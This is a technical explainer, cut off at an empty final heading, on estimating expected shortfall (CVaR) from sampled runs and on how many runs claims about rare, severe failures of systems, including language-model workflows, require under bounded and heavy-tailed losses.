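# Estimating expected shortfall from samples: how many runs a claim about rare, severe outcomes needs

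## What expected shortfall is and how it is estimated from runs

Expected shortfall measures risk as the average loss over the worst outcomes, where the user chooses what share of outcomes counts as the worst. It comes from finance, where the outcomes are a portfolio's possible profits and losses, and is often called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The same average can describe the damage a robot does in its worst thousandth of jobs, or the size of a language model's errors in the worst hundredth of the reports it drafts. In cases like these, nobody knows the distribution of outcomes in advance, so someone has to run the system many times and estimate the average from the bad runs.

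A run is one complete execution of a system. Each run has one loss L, a number that is higher for worse runs. The tail level α is a chosen fraction of runs, such as 0.01. The tail quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest loss v that at most a fraction α of runs exceed, so that P(L > v) ≤ α. Expected shortfall (ES) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs. With a smaller α, ES covers rarer outcomes and is the same or higher. At α = 1, ES is the mean loss over all runs.

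The level is easy to misread. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) write it as 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 to mean the worst 10%, 5% or 1%, and many papers follow this convention. A level of 0.99 in those papers corresponds to α = 0.01.

### Why not the mean, or the quantile?

System A has a loss of 1 on every run. System B has no loss on 99% of its runs and a loss of 100 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean loss of 1, so the mean does not distinguish them. At α = 0.01 the tail quantile is 1 for A and 0 for B, so anyone comparing quantiles would pick B as the safer system, even if its rare loss were 10,000 instead of 100. ES at the same level is 1 for A and 100 for B.

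In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain that the quantile gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, while ES gives the expected loss in those cases. They thought it strange that banks and regulators had settled on the smallest loss, and a reader who cares about severe outcomes will probably agree.

They also objected that the tail quantiles of a system's parts can add up to less than the tail quantile of the whole. Suppose two components fail independently, each causing a loss of 100 on 4% of runs. At α = 0.05, each component has a tail quantile of 0. But at least one of them fails on 7.84% of runs, so the tail quantile of the total loss is 100. ES is 80 for each component and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the ES of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate ES values, so an assessor can use that sum as a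 conservative estimate.

Interest in ES for AI systems starts from the fact that averaging dilutes rare, severe failures. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a language-model workflow that answers correctly on most runs but occasionally makes a severe numerical error. Two such workflows can have nearly the same average score but very different worst runs. Each run also takes several model calls, so the evaluation budget often limits how well anyone can measure the rare failures.

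### The minimisation formula

"The average over the worst fraction α" sounds like a recipe in two steps: find the quantile, then average what lies beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that a single minimisation does both:

ES = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }

Here (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold t, or zero if it doesn't. The formula's total is lowest when t equals the tail quantile v. Raising t slightly increases the leading t by that amount and reduces the excess term by the same amount times P(L > t)/α. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of runs lie above t, and rises once fewer than α do. Any other t gives a number at least as large as ES, so a poor guess at the threshold overstates the risk when the distribution is known.

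The formula also deals with ties, and harm scores tie all the time: a grader hands out whole numbers from 1 to 5, or a test has only a pass and a fail. Suppose many runs share exactly the loss v, and let p be the share of runs strictly above it, with p smaller than α. Put t = v in the formula and rearrange:

ES = { E[L; L > v] + (α − p)·v } / α

The term E[L; L > v] is what the runs above v contribute to the mean of L. Those runs count in full but make up only p of the required α, so the formula fills the remaining α − p with runs at v and leaves out the rest of the tied runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile.

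A plain conditional mean has to include all of the tied runs or none of them. The mean loss given L ≥ v includes too many runs and is too low, while the mean given L > v includes too few and is too high. The 1999 paper avoided the issue by assuming that the distribution had no jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dropped the assumption and proved the formula for any loss with a finite mean. Acerbi and Tasche had reached the same quantity by subtracting the surplus of tied runs from the conditional mean.

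The distinction still matters when reading current work. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, first define CVaR as the mean loss given L ≥ v, then use the minimisation formula, which they note holds without continuity. The two definitions agree for a continuous loss but differ for a score with ties at the quantile, where the formula gives ES and the conditional mean does not.

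The tie rule also keeps ES from jumping when α changes. A slightly smaller α can move the quantile from one score to the next, but ES changes smoothly because it equals the average of the tail quantiles at all levels between 0 and α.

### From a list of runs to an estimate

The plain estimator of ES from n runs is the average of the worst αn losses. If αn is not a whole number, the estimator sums the worst ⌊αn⌋ losses, adds the next-worst loss multiplied by the fractional part of αn, and divides the total by αn.

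Here are 20 losses, already sorted:

40, 14, 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The mean of the 20 runs is 4.7. At α = 0.1, αn is 2, so the estimate is the average of the two worst runs, (40 + 14)/2 = 27. At α = 0.125, αn is 2.5, so the third-worst run gets half weight and the estimate is (40 + 14 + 0.5 × 9)/2.5 = 23.4.

The minimisation formula gives the same answers when the average over the 20 runs replaces the expectation. At α = 0.1 and t = 9, two runs exceed the threshold, by 31 and by 5, so the formula gives 9 + 36/2 = 27. A threshold of 14 gives 14 + 26/2, also 27, as does any threshold between 9 and 14. Thresholds outside that range give higher values, such as 29.5 at t = 5 and 30 at t = 20.

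Acerbi and Tasche use a slightly simpler version, which rounds αn down and averages that many of the worst runs. The rounding hardly matters for large n but can matter a lot for small n. With 20 runs and α = 0.01, αn is 0.2, so rounding down leaves nothing to average, while the fractional version returns 40, the worst loss. The fractional version also returns 40 for every other α of 0.05 or less. When α is below 1/n, the sample has no information to distinguish one tail level from another, and the estimate is just the largest loss in the sample.

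Even at α = 0.1, the estimate of 27 is an average of only two of the 20 losses. If the run that scored 40 had scored 2 instead, the two worst losses would have been 14 and 9, and the estimate would have been 11.5. The other 18 runs establish where the tail begins, but their losses are not included in the average.

The plain estimator also underestimates expected shortfall on average, which is a problem for safety claims because it understates the risk. The sample expression is correct on average for any threshold fixed beforehand. But the estimator uses whichever threshold makes the expression smallest for the runs at hand, and the average of those minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, which is the true expected shortfall.

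### An exact case, stated in returns

Bourigault and colleagues give an example in which a system earns a return of 0 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08, and 1 with probability 0.88. Low returns are bad, so the worst 10% of outcomes includes all of the zeros, which have probability 0.04, and enough of the 0.5s to make up the other 0.06. The average return over this 10% is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5)/0.10 = 0.3.

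We can restate this as a loss, L = 1 − return, so that a perfect run loses nothing. The losses are then 1, 0.5 and 0 with the same probabilities, and the tail quantile at α = 0.1 is 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 + (0.04 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.7, which is 1 minus the 0.3 obtained for returns. The mean loss is only 0.08. The conditional mean over runs with L ≥ 0.5 is too low, at 0.67, and the one over runs with L > 0.5 is too high, at 1.

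If a run loses 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, ES is p/α when p is below α, and 1 when p is α or more. With a pass-or-fail score, ES is therefore a rescaled failure probability, capped at 1, and measuring severity requires a finer score.

Papers differ in direction as well as in level, sometimes both at once. For the worst 1% of outcomes the conventions are these:

| Source | How it writes the level | What it measures |
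|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 | β = 0.99 (α is the threshold t) | loss, high is bad |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002 | α = 0.99 | loss, high is bad |
| Acerbi and Tasche, 2001 | α = 0.01 | profit, low is bad |
| Mulumudi and colleagues | α = 0.01 | loss, high is bad |
| Bourigault and colleagues | α = 0.01 | return, low is bad |

Acerbi and Tasche put a minus sign in front of the average so that a risky portfolio gets a high number. Bourigault and colleagues do not, so a high number in their results is good.

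### How close, how sure, and how independent

An estimate from runs is itself random: another n runs would give another figure. A claim about it therefore needs an accuracy ε and a confidence 1 − δ. The estimate is good enough if it lies within ε of the true ES with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability refers to the drawing of the n runs. (A developer who only needs a ceiling on ES can ask for a certificate instead, an upper bound that holds with stated confidence.)

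In the three-outcome system, 20 runs are too few to meet this standard. The chance that the worst outcome never appears in 20 runs is 0.96 to the power 20, or about 44%. When it doesn't appear, the estimate is at most 0.5, while the true value is 0.7. So 20 runs can't give an accuracy of 0.1 with 90% confidence, or even with 60%. With 100 runs, the chance of missing the worst outcome falls below 2%, but the number of bad runs still varies from sample to sample.

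The accuracy ε is absolute, so it has the same units as the loss. Relative accuracy divides the error by the true ES. In the example, the same absolute error of 0.07 is a relative error of 10% if one reports the loss of 0.7, and of 23% if one reports the return of 0.3. Relative error therefore makes sense only on a scale whose zero means something, such as no harm done. On such a scale it is often more useful than absolute error, since an error of 1,000 dollars is trivial for a loss in the millions but too large to be useful for a loss of 500. The number of runs needed can depend on which kind of accuracy is used, so a fair comparison of two results requires checking this first.

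All of this assumes plain sampling, with n independent runs from the system as people actually use it. We learn almost nothing about other prompts by running one prompt a thousand times. Runs that share a cached state, a faulty tool or a single day's traffic tend to go wrong together, and a cluster of them may carry little more information than one run. Even mild dependence weakens the error bounds. For sequences in which the influence of one observation on later ones decays exponentially, Mulumudi and colleagues obtain bounds in which n/log n replaces n. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 such observations is the same as for about 1,090 independent ones.

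A sample of n independent runs contains about αn tail runs. At α = 0.1, the 20 losses included two tail runs. Getting two at α = 0.0001 would take about 20,000 runs, and two is far too few even at α = 0.1. The number of tail runs needed depends on the accuracy ε and on how widely losses vary within the tail, which is hard to know before seeing them. The problem is to find n as a function of α, ε and the shape of the tail.

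## A harm score with an upper limit: why rarer tails need more runs

Suppose every run gets a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst result the scoring scale allows). Dividing by the maximum puts any non-negative score with a known maximum on this scale. Because the loss has an upper limit, we can give a number of runs that is enough for every system scored this way. This number grows in proportion to 1/α, so a tail ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs. Some systems need far fewer runs, while several published guarantees require far more because their proofs make little use of the tail's specific properties.

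### How much the two estimates vary

When n is large, the errors of the sample quantile and of the plain ES estimator both follow a normal curve around zero. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, give the two variances. If f(v) is the density of losses at the tail quantile v, they are

Var(quantile estimate) ≈ α(1 − α) / (n·f(v)²)

Var(ES estimate) ≈ Var[(L − v)₊] / (n·α²)

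The first formula starts from the share of runs above v. Each run lands above v with probability α, so this share has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/n). Dividing by the density of losses at v converts an error in the share into an error in the sample quantile. When few losses lie near v, the density is low, so a small error in the share causes a large error in the sample quantile.

The second formula is exactly the variance the estimate would have if v were known. The estimate would then be v plus the average excess over v divided by α. We don't know v, but the minimisation formula for ES is flat at its lowest point, so a small error in v changes the result only by an amount of the order of the error squared, which is negligible for large n.

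To see what α does here, let m and s² be the mean and variance of the excess L − v among runs in the worst fraction α. All other runs have an excess of zero. Then

E[(L − v)₊] = αm

E[(L − v)₊²] = α(s² + m²)

Var[(L − v)₊] = α(s² + m²) − α²m² = α(s² + (1 − α)m²)

and dividing by nα² gives

Var(ES estimate) ≈ (s² + (1 − α)m²) / (αn)

The s² part is the ordinary error of averaging αn tail runs. The m² part arises because the number of runs above v varies from sample to sample, and a sample with too many of them gives too high an estimate. At α = 1 every run is in the tail, so the m² part vanishes, leaving the usual variance of a mean.

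The variance of the estimate depends on the number of runs only through αn, the expected number of tail runs, in the denominator. The limit on the loss also caps the numerator. The square of an excess between 0 and 1 is no larger than the excess itself, so s² + m² is at most m, and m is at most ES. The variance is therefore at most ES/(αn), which is at most 1/(αn) since ES is at most 1.

These formulas are approximations for large samples. Gao and Wang (2011), in *Asymptotic behavior of the empirical conditional value-at-risk*, proved a Berry–Esseen bound for the ES estimator, which limits how far its distribution can be from the normal curve at a given n. αn, rather than n, is the number to check before trusting the normal curve.

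### A harm that either happens or does not

If a system causes a loss of 1 with probability α/2 and no loss otherwise, its tail quantile is 0 and its ES is (α/2)/α = 0.5. Half of the runs in the worst fraction α are harmful and half are harmless, so m = 0.5 and s² = 0.25. The variance of the estimate is then (1 − α/2)/(2αn).

For an accuracy of ±0.1 with 95% confidence, 1.96 standard deviations must fit into 0.1. That gives n = 384 × (1 − α/2)/(2α), or:

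| α | Chance of harm per run | Runs needed | Expected tail runs | Expected harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 19,000 | 191 | 96 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 192,000 | 192 | 96 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 2 million | 192 million | 192 | 96 |

Every row has almost the same number of tail runs. With 96 harmful runs expected, the actual number has a standard deviation of nearly 10, and 1.96 times that is about 19 runs, or a tenth of the 192 tail runs. Halving the error to ±0.05 takes four times as many runs, or 76,000 at α = 0.01.

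Estimating ES takes more runs when the harm is more common within the tail. If the harm's probability is 0.9α, ES is 0.9 and the same accuracy takes about 34,000 runs at α = 0.01. The variance is then close to its upper limit of 1/(αn).

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than improving the accuracy. According to Deo and Murthy, plain sampling needs on the order of 1/(αδε²) runs, where ε is the relative error and logarithms are ignored. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a factor of 1/δ. In the example at α = 0.01, it gives 99,500 runs, compared with 19,000 from the normal curve. With the normal curve, or with the exponential bounds discussed below, the number of runs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.001, which multiplies the number of runs by 2.8 under the normal curve and by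 50 under Chebyshev's inequality.

### Why 1/α is the worst case

If the loss is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its tail quantile is 1 − α, and the excess over it is spread evenly between 0 and α. Then m = α/2 and s² = α²/12, so both shrink with α. The formula then gives a variance of (α/3 − α²/4)/n, which falls as the tail gets rarer. Estimating expected shortfall to within ±0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 118,000 runs at α = 0.1 but only 12,700 at α = 0.01.

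At ±0.1 and α = 0.01, the formula gives an n of about 1.3, but it isn't valid here because a sample that small usually contains no losses from the tail and the normal curve does not apply. The exact answer is also small, at 28 runs. ES is 0.995, and with so few runs the estimate is the largest loss in the sample, which is above 0.895 with 95% probability. Even at α = 0.000001, 29 runs are enough.

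With the evenly spread loss, ES is easier to estimate than the quantile. The density is 1 everywhere, so the quantile estimate has a variance of α(1 − α)/n, about three times that of the ES estimate. Deo and Murthy describe ES as harder to estimate than the quantile, and for many losses it is.

The results above are for absolute error. Suppose we instead want to estimate the gap between ES and the maximum, which is α/2, to within 10% of its value. The permitted error then shrinks in proportion to α, so its square shrinks in proportion to α², while the variance shrinks only in proportion to α. The number of runs needed therefore grows as 1/α again.

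The number of runs needed for the 0/1 harm followed the 1/α rule because each row of its table described a different system, with a harm half as likely as the tail. For a single system, the number needed can rise and then fall as α shrinks. If the chance of harm is fixed at 1 in 2,000, α = 0.001 corresponds to the middle row, which needs 192,000 runs. At α = 0.0001, the whole tail consists of harmful runs, so ES is 1. A sample of 6,000 runs has a 95% probability of containing at least one harmful run, which is enough to bring the estimate to 1.

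So the number of runs needed grows as 1/α for the hardest bounded distribution at each α, but not necessarily for every distribution. An assessor who doesn't know the distribution still has to plan for the hardest case, because a small sample can't show whether an easier one applies. Suppose one system's losses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a second system is the same except that one run in 200, on average, has a loss of 1. At α = 0.01, ES is about 0.5 for the first system and about 0.75 for the second. A sample of 29 runs from the second system will contain no loss of 1 about 86% of the time, and then it looks just like a sample from the first.

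### Hiding an ordinary average in the tail

No estimator can reduce the number of runs the plain estimator needs by more than a constant factor. Mansouri (2026) shows this in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, using a construction called tail embedding. The paper is mainly about estimation that protects the privacy of individual records, but the construction does not depend on privacy.

Suppose we want to know the mean loss μ of a system X whose losses lie between 0 and 1. We can build a second system that runs X with probability α and otherwise does nothing, with a loss of 0. The second system's ES at level α is exactly μ.

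The minimisation formula proves it. Write E_X for an average over runs of X alone. Since X runs with probability α, dividing by α in the formula cancels that probability, and there are three cases for the threshold t:

- At t = 0 the formula gives E[L]/α, which is μ.
- For t above 0 it gives t + E_X[(L − t)₊], which equals E_X[max(L, t)] and so is at least μ.
- For t below 0 it gives μ + |t|(1 − α)/α, which is also at least μ.

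The minimum is therefore μ.

Suppose a method could estimate ES to within ε from n runs, for every loss between 0 and 1. We could then use it to estimate ordinary means. We flip a coin that lands heads with probability α n times, listing a new observation of X for each head and a 0 for each tail, and give the list to the method. Its answer would be within ε of μ, the mean of X. Yet the list contains only about αn observations of X, and the zeros carry no information about X because we added them ourselves. Mansouri sets aside 4αn observations of X, which makes the chance of running out of them exponentially small in αn.

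Estimating a mean to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations in the worst case, whatever the method. The ES method therefore needs αn to be at least of order 1/ε², so n must be at least of order 1/(αε²).

We can quantify this by comparing two systems. System A causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.5α, so its ES is 0.5. System B causes the same loss with probability just over 0.7α, so its ES is just over 0.7. Any method that estimates ES to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence will give an estimate of 0.6 or below for A and above 0.6 for B, with at most a 5% chance of error for each. It can therefore test which system produced the runs.

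The two systems differ only in the number of harmful runs, so the best possible test compares that number with a cut-off. The counts differ by 0.2αn on average. To keep both error rates at 5%, this gap must be at least 1.645 times the sum of the counts' standard deviations, √(0.5αn) and √(0.7αn), so αn must be at least about 161. At α = 0.01, no method can guarantee this accuracy for all bounded losses with fewer than about 16,000 runs. Plain estimation needs 19,000 for system A.

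The threshold in this example is 0, but knowing this would not help an assessor. Mansouri makes the same point about private estimation, where the difficulty is in averaging the tail and remains even when the tail's starting point is known exactly.

Mansouri also proves a matching upper bound on the error of the plain estimator. For every loss between 0 and 1 and any u of at least 1, the error is at most a constant times √(u/(αn)), except with probability 4e^(−u), with no additional factor of log(1/α). Together, the two bounds show that plain sampling needs on the order of 1/(αε²) runs when we know nothing about the loss except its limits. The proof doesn't specify the constant, so an assessor can't use it to calculate how many runs to do.

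### Guarantees with a stated number of runs

Safety claims often need a guarantee, which a normal approximation does not provide. Proofs of such guarantees usually give the width of the error margin. If the width is proportional to 1/√(αn), the number of runs needed for a given width grows as 1/α, but if it is proportional to 1/(α√n), the number grows as 1/α².

In an early result, Brown (2007) proved in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* that the chance of a given error falls exponentially with n when losses are bounded. The bound is tighter for "optimistic deviations", where the estimate understates the risk. The number of runs needed to control these errors grows as 1/α, and the dependence on α is worse for errors in the other direction. The tighter bound is the relevant one for an assessor who wants a ceiling on ES, since a ceiling has to guard against optimistic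 errors.

Brown's proof assumed a continuous loss, which excludes pass-or-fail scores and most grading scales. Wang and Gao refined the analysis in 2010 and obtained the correct dependence on α, but they still needed both a lower and an upper limit on the loss. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson review this history in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020).

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, dropped the continuity assumption and needed a limit on only one side. Their lower bound on ES is always tighter than Brown's. Their upper bound was also significantly tighter in most of their experiments, but its width is proportional to 1/α and Brown's to 1/√α, so Brown's must be tighter when the tail is rare enough.

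The published paper wrongly stated that the upper bound did not depend on the largest possible loss. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest, so the method can't provide an upper bound for a system whose largest possible loss is unknown.

### Where the extra factor of 1/α comes from

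Thomas and Learned-Miller built their bounds on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which compares the true distribution function with the sample's. The true function, F(x), is the probability that a loss is at most x, and the sample's is the share of runs with a loss of at most x. In the two-sided form given in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018), the chance that the two functions differ by more than η anywhere is at most 2e^(−2nη²), where n is the number of runs. A band extending η above and below the sample's function therefore contains the whole true function with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nη²).

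It takes little work to turn the band into a statement about ES. The average excess over a threshold t is the area under the curve 1 − F(x) from t to 1:

E[(L − t)₊] = ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx, from t to 1

If the curve is wrong by at most η, an area of width at most 1 is also wrong by at most η. The minimisation formula divides this area by α, so its value at every t between 0 and 1 is wrong by at most η/α. The same bound holds for its minimum, which is the ES.

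For an error of at most ε we need η = αε. Setting 2e^(−2nη²) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2α²ε²)

At α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the DKW figure is about 1.8 million runs. That is 97 times the 19,000 runs that the normal approximation gave for the 0/1 harm with the same settings. At α = 0.001, the DKW figure is 184 million runs, 960 times as many as needed.

Most of the excess comes from the band's constant width. The band has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the sample distribution function varies most and its standard deviation is 0.5/√n. At the edge of the worst 1%, the standard deviation is only about 0.1/√n, a fifth as large. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the constant width accounts for a factor of 25. Another factor of 2 comes from the harm in the example being half as common as the tail.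 The remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from using an exponential bound instead of the normal curve.

Mansouri shows that changing a single run can change the estimate by at most 1/(αn), and that a change this large is possible. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool for functions of independent observations, turns this limit into a bound on how far the estimate strays from its own average. The required number of runs is again ln(2/δ)/(2α²ε²). The inequality treats all n runs as if each could move the estimate that far, but in a typical sample only about αn of them have much influence.

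Two later papers write the DKW ceiling in a form that is easier to read, *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). The first of them states that the result is equivalent to the bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller. Let b be the largest possible loss and let η be √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the one-sided margin. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

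ES ≤ (1 − η/α) × (sample ES at level α − η) + (η/α) × b

The ceiling is the expected shortfall we would get if a fraction η of all runs had the worst possible loss, b, and the worst runs in the sample filled the rest of the tail. If η is at least α, the assumed losses take up the whole tail and the ceiling is b, whatever the sample contains. At α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this happens with any sample of fewer than about 15,000 runs. With b = 1, even 10,000 runs with no harm would give a ceiling of 1. For a pass-or-fail score, a direct calculation of the kind used for tests with no failures gives a much lower ceiling.

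For the 0/1 harm with an ES of 0.5, the ceiling comes down to 0.6 only after about 1.5 million runs.

Both papers developed these formulas to bound the ES of one system from runs of another, such as an approximation that takes less computation. If the two distribution functions can differ by up to d, the margin grows from η to η + d, and more runs do not reduce d. At α = 0.01, a d of 0.005 is enough to replace the losses in half of the tail with b when calculating the bound. The bound is therefore useful only if the two distribution functions differ by much less than α.

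### What a low expected shortfall saves

Mhammedi and colleagues avoid the uniform band. They give each run a weight of 1/α if its loss is above v and 0 if it is below, with a partial weight for ties at v. The mean of the weighted losses is exactly ES, so the problem becomes estimating an ordinary mean. The weighted losses can be as large as 1/α, but large values are rare, and their mean square is at most ES/α. Most of the bound then follows from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range. The bound also needs a correction because the weights average 1 over the true distribution but only roughly 1 in a sample.

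For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the true ES exceeds the estimate by no more than

max{ √(12·ES·ln(1/δ) / (5αn)), 3·ln(1/δ) / (αn) } + ES × { √(ln(1/δ) / (2αn)) + ln(1/δ) / (3αn) }

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. All the constants are explicit, and n appears only together with α. To rule out an understatement of more than 0.1 with 95% confidence when ES is 0.5, this bound needs about 79,000 runs at α = 0.01. The DKW ceiling needs 1.5 million for the same claim, and a one-sided normal approximation, which guarantees nothing, needs 13,500.

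The constants are large enough that DKW is sometimes the better choice. For this harm, the two bounds need the same number of runs at α ≈ 0.19. DKW needs fewer runs above that level and more below it, where its extra factor of 1/α outweighs its smaller constants. A similar tradeoff between constants and rates probably explains why Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound beat Brown's in most of their experiments despite its worse dependence on α.

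This bound has ES under the square root, where earlier bounds have the full range of the loss. A good system therefore takes fewer runs to certify than a mediocre one at the same absolute accuracy. If ES is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the number of runs falls from 79,000 to about 12,700. The saving is limited because the term 3·ln(1/δ)/(αn) remains even as ES goes to zero. That term requires n to grow as 1/α, but only as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

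The reverse is true for relative accuracy. For a 0/1 harm with probability p below α, a 10% error in ES is a 10% error in p. Estimating p to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384/p runs, so a safer system needs more runs.

Using the bound directly would require knowing the true ES, so Mhammedi and colleagues rearrange it to have only the sample estimate on the right-hand side. They also conjecture that a similar improvement in the dependence on α is possible for some losses with no upper limit, where their bounds still have the extra factor.

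The dependence on α for bounded losses is as follows:

| Bound | Runs for a ceiling on ES | Runs for a floor under ES | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 1/α | 1/α² | continuous loss, limits on both sides |
| Wang and Gao | 1/α | 1/α | limits on both sides |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1/α² | 1/α² | a limit on one side |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 1/α, fewer if ES is low | none given | loss between 0 and 1 |
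| Mansouri | 1/α | 1/α | limits on both sides, constant unspecified |

Suppose an assessor scores M candidate systems on the same n tasks and keeps the one with the lowest estimated ES. This choice favours candidates whose estimates are low by chance, so the error margin has to hold for all M estimates at once. Mansouri shows that the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of M. If 100 candidates each had the 0/1 harm with an ES of 0.5, about 60,000 tasks would keep all 100 estimates within 0.1 of the truth at α = 0.01 with 95% confidence, compared with 19,000 for a single candidate.

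The choice of upper limit can increase the number of runs by far more than that. Every figure above measures ε as a fraction of the largest possible loss. If losses range from 0 to b and ε is in the same units, the worst-case number of runs is of order b²/(αε²). On a scale that ends at a million dollars, an accuracy of 1,000 dollars is 0.001 of the maximum, and the 0/1 harm with an ES of half the maximum needs 191 million runs at α = 0.01.

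The DKW ceiling adds (η/α) × b even if no run came near the upper limit b. With 1.5 million runs at α = 0.01, this term is a tenth of b, so an assessor who doubles b as a precaution raises the certified risk even if no run was worse. If the harm score has no upper limit, the added term is infinite.

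## Losses with no upper limit: how heavy tails raise the cost

Money lost, records leaked and hours of downtime have no natural maximum. For such losses, the number of runs needed depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows, and on whether the assessor fixes the error in absolute units or as a percentage of ES. If the probability falls exponentially, the 1/α rule still holds. If the loss has a heavy tail, meaning the probability falls only as a power of the loss's size, the number of runs needed for a fixed absolute error grows faster than 1/α, sometimes as 1/α³ or faster.

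### An exponential loss

Suppose P(L > x) = e^(−x), which makes the mean loss 1. The tail quantile v is then ln(1/α). Among runs above v, the excess over v has the same distribution as the original loss, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. ES is therefore ln(1/α) + 1, and the variance formula for the plain estimator gives

Var(ES estimate) ≈ (2 − α) / (αn)

The density of losses at v is α, so the sample quantile has variance (1 − α)/(αn). Estimating ES to the same absolute error takes about twice as many runs as estimating the quantile.

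Proven bounds for this kind of loss require more runs. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) covers every light-tailed loss, meaning one whose large values become rare at least exponentially fast. For small errors, its bound requires n to grow as 1/α² or faster. The bound has the same extra factor of 1/α as the DKW bound for losses with an upper limit, and its constant depends on the unknown distribution.

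### A Pareto loss

The Pareto distribution, the standard example of a heavy tail, has P(L > x) = x^(−a) for x of at least 1. The tail is heavier when a is smaller. With a = 3, doubling x makes a loss above x eight times less likely.

The tail quantile is v = α^(−1/a), and ES is v·a/(a − 1). Losses above v follow the original distribution multiplied by v, so the spread of losses within the tail grows in proportion to v. When a is above 2 and α is small, the two variances are

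Var(ES estimate) ≈ 2v² / ((a − 1)(a − 2)αn)

Var(quantile estimate) ≈ v² / (a²αn)

At a = 3, the variance of the ES estimate is v²/(αn), which equals α^(−5/3)/n because v² = α^(−2/3). Keeping the same absolute error for a tail 100 times rarer therefore takes 100^(5/3), or about 2,150, times as many runs.

If the permitted error is a percentage of ES, it grows in proportion to v as well, and v cancels. The cost then grows only as 1/α. The number of runs for 95% confidence, from the normal curve, is:

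| Loss | α | ES | Runs for ±0.1 | Runs for ±10% of ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.01 | 5.6 | 76,000 | 2,400 |
| Exponential | 0.0001 | 10.2 | 7.7 million | 74,000 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.01 | 7.0 | 826,000 | 17,000 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.0001 | 32.3 | 1.8 billion | 1.7 million |

For the exponential loss, the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows by a factor of only 30, because the variance grows as 1/α while ES nearly doubles. Relative accuracy is usually enough to compare two systems, but showing that ES is below a fixed sum of money requires absolute accuracy near that sum.

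The Pareto figures are too low at high confidence. Under the normal curve, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at α = 0.01 multiplies the number of runs required by 2.8, from 17,000 to 48,000. But about 0.12% of samples of that size contain a single loss large enough to add 10% to the estimate. This exceeds the 0.1% chance of error allowed at 99.9% confidence, so 48,000 runs are too few.

### Is the quantile cheaper to estimate?

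For a Pareto loss, estimating ES takes 2a²/((a − 1)(a − 2)) times as many runs as estimating the quantile to the same absolute error. This ratio is 9 at a = 3, 17 at a = 2.5 and 80 at a = 2.1, and it falls towards 2, the ratio for an exponential loss, as a grows. At the same relative error the ratio is smaller, because ES is larger than the quantile. It is 4 at a = 3.

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), at the Bank of Japan, also found that ES needs a larger sample than value at risk for the same accuracy. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, found that risk forecasts from small samples are extremely uncertain, and that value at risk forecasts are more accurate than ES forecasts.

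The choice of levels can reverse whether the quantile or ES is easier to estimate. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* compares the quantile of the worst 1% with ES over the worst 2.5%, and favours the quantile when tails are heavier. The formulas above give the same pattern. For the exponential loss, the variance is 99/n for the quantile at α = 0.01 and 79/n for ES at α = 0.025, so ES is slightly easier to estimate. For the Pareto loss with a = 3, the variances are 237/n and 465/n, so the quantile is easier.

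Estimating the quantile takes fewer runs because it ignores the sizes of the losses beyond it, but this also makes it a poorer measure of severe harm. Yamai and Yoshiba compare the two measures in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (2002). They find that ES is better at capturing tail risk, more consistent with expected utility and better at adding up across parts, but that its estimates are less stable. In their work on market stress, they warn that both measures can understate the risk of fat-tailed securities, though the problem is smaller for ES.

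### When the variance is infinite

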